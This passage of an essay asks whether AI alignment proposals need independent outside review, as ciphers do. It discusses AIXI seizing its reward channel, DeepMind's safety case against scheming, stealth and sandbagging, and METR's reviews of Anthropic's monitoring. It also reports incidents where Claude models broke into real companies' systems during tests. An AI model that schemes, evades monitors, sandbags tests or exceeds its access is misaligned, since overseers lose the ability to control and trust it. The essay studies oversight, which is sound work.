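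A commenter replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering in "whether the system is thinking back", and that an AI is a system that thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but he wanted researchers to avoid creating one. The commenter accepted that training is neutral but still thought that most training goals would produce a misaligned AI, so developers would need the security mindset when choosing the goal. The commenter also pointed out that parents childproof their homes.

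Yudkowsky and his critic agree that an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, though Yudkowsky calls this "a large 'if'". They disagree mostly about how often ordinary training goes wrong (p). Another critic expects less trouble because useful AI systems will have to learn common-sense rules and will probably be uncertain about their goals, and so will avoid extreme actions. If so, a system is much less likely to do anything like encrypting endless zeros to earn a better compression score.

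Pope's 99% also needs some care. If each training run independently has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous AI, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A developer also may not be able to confirm the 99% figure, because a capable AI with bad values might behave well during tests to pass them. Testing can therefore become adversarial even if training never does.

If Pope is right, alignment proposals start with a higher chance of being sound than ciphers do and need less review. They still need some, because people can make mistakes even without an adversary, and authors are still not good at catching their own. Even in bridge engineering, Yudkowsky writes, people scrutinise a design "just to be sure".

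### What counts as a break

An attacker who breaks a cipher can usually demonstrate it easily by reading a message or recovering a key, and the designer has to accept the result. Alignment researchers often can't agree on whether a proposal has failed. One researcher objected to the suggestion that others leave Yudkowsky to break their proposals, writing that they do try to break their own but don't agree with his diagnoses of the problems.

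The exception Yudkowsky likes to cite is AIXI, and its formula shows why nobody could dispute that it would seize its own reward channel. At each step, AIXI takes the action that maximises the total reward it expects to receive:

action = argmax E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m]

where E means the expected value and each r is a number arriving on the reward channel. Nothing in the formula refers to the programmers or to what they want the reward to stand for, so Yudkowsky says that the seizure can't be called a malfunction.

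Writing a claim as a formula doesn't guarantee that it means anything useful. The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) recalls a researcher who wanted to prove that his operating system leaked no information. When the post's author showed him that his formula for "no leaks" was true of every function, the researcher said he would have to find another. Proving the original formula would have established nothing about his system.

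Goldreich gives similar examples from encryption. Suppose you define a secure scheme as one whose key an attacker can't work out. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies this definition. If you require instead that an attacker can't recover the whole message, a scheme that encrypts only the second half may pass. Goldreich concludes that the important question is what a proof proves. He also thinks that contrived counterexamples like these are often clearer than realistic ones, and that some attacks people once considered contrived have later harmed real systems. An alignment researcher who writes a formal definition of "safe" could easily make the same mistake, so outsiders would have to examine the definition as well as the proof.

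When nobody can demonstrate a break, reviewers can also be wrong in the other direction. The earlier formula assumed that a sound scheme always passes review. Let f be the chance that a reviewer wrongly reports a fatal flaw in a sound proposal. Then

P(sound | no flaw reported) = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

where p is the chance that the proposal is sound before review and d is the detection chance, as before.

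Suppose that 50 of 100 proposals are sound, and that a reviewer objects to 40 of the 50 flawed ones. If the reviewer never objects to a sound proposal, every objection is correct, and a proposal that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. If the reviewer also objects to 20 of the sound ones, an objection is right only two times in three, and a proposal that passes has only a 75% chance of being sound.

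False alarms weaken the case for review, and there is some reason to expect them. One critic of the security industry complained that people remember a dismissed threat that turned out to be real but forget a warning that came to nothing, which creates an incentive to list everything that could go wrong. Security professionals can counter this by demanding a working attack. Alignment researchers can sometimes do the same, as Hay did with AIXI, but with a vaguer proposal they may have to accept an argument instead.

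### Whether outsiders can see the design

A good cipher can be published in full because its security depends only on the key. Publishing an alignment proposal in full is sometimes riskier. A method for keeping a system under control may also reveal how to make it more capable, and a test for dangerous knowledge may have to contain some of that knowledge. A monitoring scheme may work only while the AI doesn't know the details. Kerckhoffs would have considered that a flaw, but developers might still want to use the scheme while they look for something better.

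Cryptographers now face a version of this problem too. In late November 2026, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were holding back cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. Anthropic took a middle course with the lattice results. According to CIRG, Anthropic shared them with several CIRG members on November 16, two weeks before the panel's public statement. The panel also asked AI companies to report which systems they had tried to attack, which had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Such reports would answer one of the questions left open by HAWK's two years of survival, which is how much it had been attacked.

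Confidential review of this sort is possible for alignment proposals, but it is less likely to find flaws than publication. Suppose each outsider has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it is 23% with five chosen reviewers and 99% with a hundred readers of a published paper. The developer also chooses the five, which makes independence less likely. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason not to publish some proposals, but a poor reason to have only their authors check them.

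### Presuming failure without looking

A low p can also become an excuse for not reviewing a proposal. People argued about this in a discussion of QACI, an alignment plan that would give an AI a mathematically defined goal built around the answers a simulated researcher would give. A commenter agreed that almost all clever schemes are doomed, but thought that researchers who let this stop them from asking how and whether each scheme fails were guaranteed never to find one that works. The commenter took the security mindset to mean looking for flaws, which people may not bother to do if they are already sure the flaws exist.

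Another participant defined the security mindset differently, writing that looking for flaws is only ordinary paranoia, while the security mindset requires a really good reason to believe that there are none. Someone else suggested that clever schemes are a problem because they have many moving parts, each resting on an assumption that an intelligent adversary could exploit. A defender of QACI would have loved a plan without moving parts but didn't expect to get one, and thought QACI was fairly simple compared with other plans.

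Extra parts can do harm. Yudkowsky gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine, whose designers added a "reflector" that passed each letter back through the wheels. This complicated the machine, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers. However, that is a specific flaw, and someone had to study the machine to find it. "Too many moving parts" is a reason to look harder at QACI, but it doesn't identify what would go wrong.

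A reviewer who rejects every proposal without reading it provides no evidence about which ones are sound. If only 5% are sound, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, but d and f in the formula are both 100%, so a rejected proposal still has a 5% chance of being sound. Yudkowsky presumes that an idea fails until it has survived a sustained attack, which someone has to carry out. He also wants critics to ask what in a broken idea "is still useful", which they can't do without understanding it.

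### How much review the objections leave

Pope's objection, like a good security reduction, would mainly raise p, the prior probability that a proposal is sound, so the proposal would need less review. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of detecting a flaw, never raises a false alarm, and works independently of the others. Someone who initially thinks 5% of proposals are sound needs eleven favourable reviews before the chance of a remaining flaw falls below 1%. Someone who starts at 90% needs four, so even an optimist who accepts the 1% standard still needs outside review.

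Vague proposals and secrecy damage the argument more because they make each review less informative. If reviewers can't see the design, d falls, and if nobody can settle whether an objection is correct, f rises. When d is no higher than f, even eleven favourable reviews give no reason to think a proposal is safer than it seemed before them.

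## What outside review of AI safety arguments has found

According to premise 3, people with no stake in a scheme find flaws that its author misses. In AI safety, most of the evidence on this comes from a few reviews of Google DeepMind and Anthropic documents, published since October 2025. The reviewers' access varied widely, and it largely determined the kinds of flaw they could find.

### DeepMind's safety case

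In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

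severe harm → (top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness)

not (top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness)

therefore, no severe harm

where the arrow means "requires". The logic is valid, so a critic has to show that one of the premises is false or poorly supported. DeepMind used tests to show that Gemini lacked the abilities. To show that severe harm requires stealth, it relied mainly on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

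Six people reviewed this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which appeared in April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four months of full-time work in total. The team had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from what DeepMind had published.

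The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, a technique safety engineers use to counter the confirmation bias of whoever wrote the argument. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns, so that nobody's early opinion would steer the others. The team then made its own list of ways an AI used inside Google might cause severe harm. Two members each went through half of the argument step by step and criticised each other's work.

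Many of the problems the reviewers found were missing definitions. The safety case didn't define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said society should decide what qualifies. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

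Their most interesting objection is to the premise that severe harm requires stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth. In each case, a single bad change got past ordinary controls and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

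Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so only CrowdStrike strictly meets it. Both cases were also accidents. An AI that wanted to cause a disaster wouldn't have to pick its changes at random, and it could choose one that looked like an honest mistake. That weakens a reply DeepMind could make, which is that very few software changes end in disaster, so an AI would have to try many times and would need stealth to avoid notice. The examples show that the premise needed better support than it had, though not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such a disaster deliberately. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph about employees, with no formal threat model or worked example.

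The reviewers also thought the tests proved less than DeepMind needed. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't reliably match top human stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it couldn't do so in real use. They also objected that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on the tests). This is a very demanding standard, and it isn't clear that any developer could meet it today.

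One of the team's weaker objections was that DeepMind's either-or argument broke their preferred format, although such an argument can be sound. A developer who treated every objection like this as a fatal flaw would have a high false-alarm rate (f in the earlier formula).

All this gives premise 3 some support, because the review found gaps in a published argument by a well-resourced developer. But DeepMind had already listed several doubts about its own case, and the reviewers' criticism of human oversight builds on some of them. The reviewers themselves judged their concerns to be new and important, and nobody gave a second team inside DeepMind the same four months for comparison. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had also helped develop Assurance 2.0, the review method whose success the paper reports, so Schneier's law applies to the paper's verdict on that method too.

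The review came out ten months after the date on Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, the criticism came too late to affect that decision. The review itself took only three of those months, and closer contact with DeepMind might have shortened it. The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind hadn't published, and they suggest that they could instead have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

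Delay matters more for this kind of argument than for a cipher, which doesn't change after publication. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to increase situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these make an AI product more useful. An argument that a model lacks these abilities may therefore be right about one model but not its successor. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

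### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has worked much more closely with a developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, let METR interview staff, and revised its report in response. METR (2026) found the following May that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. These reviews led to repairs, as Counterpane's reviews of its client's cipher did, but someone outside still has to check whether each repair fixes the underlying problem or only answers the objection.

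In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

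Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. A reader who knows only that METR agreed with Anthropic can't tell which of these arguments the conclusion mainly rests on. If it rests mainly on limited capabilities, it gets weaker with every more capable model, even if nothing else changes.

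METR reached this view after reviewing Anthropic's internal version of the report, in what Jurkovic and colleagues describe as a "relatively lightweight" review. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert, impartial reviewer who had only the public version would therefore probably have overrated the monitoring.

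Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the serious flaws in a safety argument lie in reasoning anyone can read and half in evidence the developer withholds. A public reviewer who catches 80% of the flaws in the reasoning then catches 40% of all the serious flaws. Ten more public reviewers could bring the figure close to 50%, but no number could raise it above 50%. The DeepMind review fits this pattern. The reviewers found undefined terms and a doubtful premise, but they could say little about how Google actually supervised the model.

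Rounding can also hide information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

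METR had access to the private report and much other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

People outside METR benefited less from this extra access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged. METR is now in the position of a designer whose work nobody else can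 attack. Its staff disagreed about how much faster Anthropic's progress had become, and outsiders can't go through the evidence to see who was right.

### Finding flaws before the reviewer arrives

Outside review may also help by prompting developers to recheck their own work. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and reported three incidents in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

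Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, while preparing to show its records to someone else. This is only one case, and Anthropic might have discovered the gap anyway, but it is evidence for a benefit that premise 3 leaves out. The prospect of review can make the builder more likely to find flaws itself, at least those that a more careful search would expose.

### Why so few people try to break proposals

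Most alignment proposals don't get anything like this attention. Navaie's pilot, in which none of ten alignment papers cited independent verification of its central claim, covered four papers on training from human feedback, three on safety testing, two on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and one on robustness. The range of 0 to 27.8% comes from a standard formula for small samples. When a sample of n papers contains no positive cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is

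z² / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96. For ten papers this gives 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. Navaie plans a larger study of at least thirty papers, with a second coder to catch mistakes in the classification. If none of thirty papers cited outside verification, the upper end would fall to about 11%.

Nine of the same ten papers discussed their own limitations in some depth, so alignment researchers seem willing to admit the weaknesses they know about. But Schneier's law concerns weaknesses that researchers miss in their own work, which they can't list in a limitations section.

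In 2022 Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger challenged readers to criticise OpenAI's published alignment plan. People wrote responses, and Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, replied. An open challenge is open to critics whom a developer wouldn't think to hire, but they get no access to internal evidence and have to find the time themselves.

The discussion under elspood's post on the security mindset includes an offer of $1,000 that nobody took up. The DeepMind review took six people working one day a week for three months, or roughly 620 hours, so a $1,000 prize for an equally thorough review would pay about $1.60 an hour. When nobody claims a prize that small, the most likely explanation is that nobody tried very hard, so the unclaimed prize is almost no evidence of whether a proposal is sound.

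Another problem raised in the same discussion, besides money, is that alignment researchers gain more status by proposing a scheme than by breaking someone else's. The lack of an agreed test for whether a scheme has been broken makes this worse, because a critic may spend weeks on an objection that the scheme's author then rejects. Critics also have to choose what to read, and an unknown author's proposal may get no more attention than an amateur's cipher on a newsgroup.

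Bounties, which elspood proposed, would give breakers money and perhaps a little status. They work best when the people running them can say in advance what counts as a success. If a proposal has a formal specification, as AIXI does, a bounty could pay for showing that the system would do something its author didn't want. For a vaguer proposal, judges would have to decide whether an argument was good enough, and if the author chose the judges, critics might reasonably doubt that they would ever be paid. AI may eventually make breakers less scarce, as the attack on HAWK suggests, but someone would still have to decide what deserves the prize.

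### Access and independence

Reviewers who see the most evidence tend to be closest to the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had granted, and METR was not independent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

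METR's published findings are some evidence against the worry that friendship makes it lenient. A reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have written "far from adequate". But the objection also applies to blind spots, which are harder to rule out. People who share an office and a professional circle with AI developers may well share their assumptions. The DeepMind reviewers, several of whom knew safety engineering, tested a premise about scheming AI against a faulty software update and an incident at a trading firm. METR might have thought of these examples, but a team with a different background is more likely to.

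The terms of a review also affect how much readers can trust its result. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, that their conclusions didn't change during its checks, and that they made only minor edits in response to its comments. A veto is a problem even when the company doesn't use it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed and can't tell how many unfavourable ones it might have stopped.

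Newer terms are better in this respect. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems since October as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's November assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. Readers then know where evidence is missing, even though they can't examine it.

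*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a similar compromise. A developer with good reason to withhold evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers, with more access for riskier deployments. The rest should be public. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers with dangerous or commercially sensitive details don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Under either scheme, critics with no ties to the developer could attack the definitions and logic, as the six reviewers did with DeepMind's, and people with access could check whether the evidence was as good as the developer claimed.
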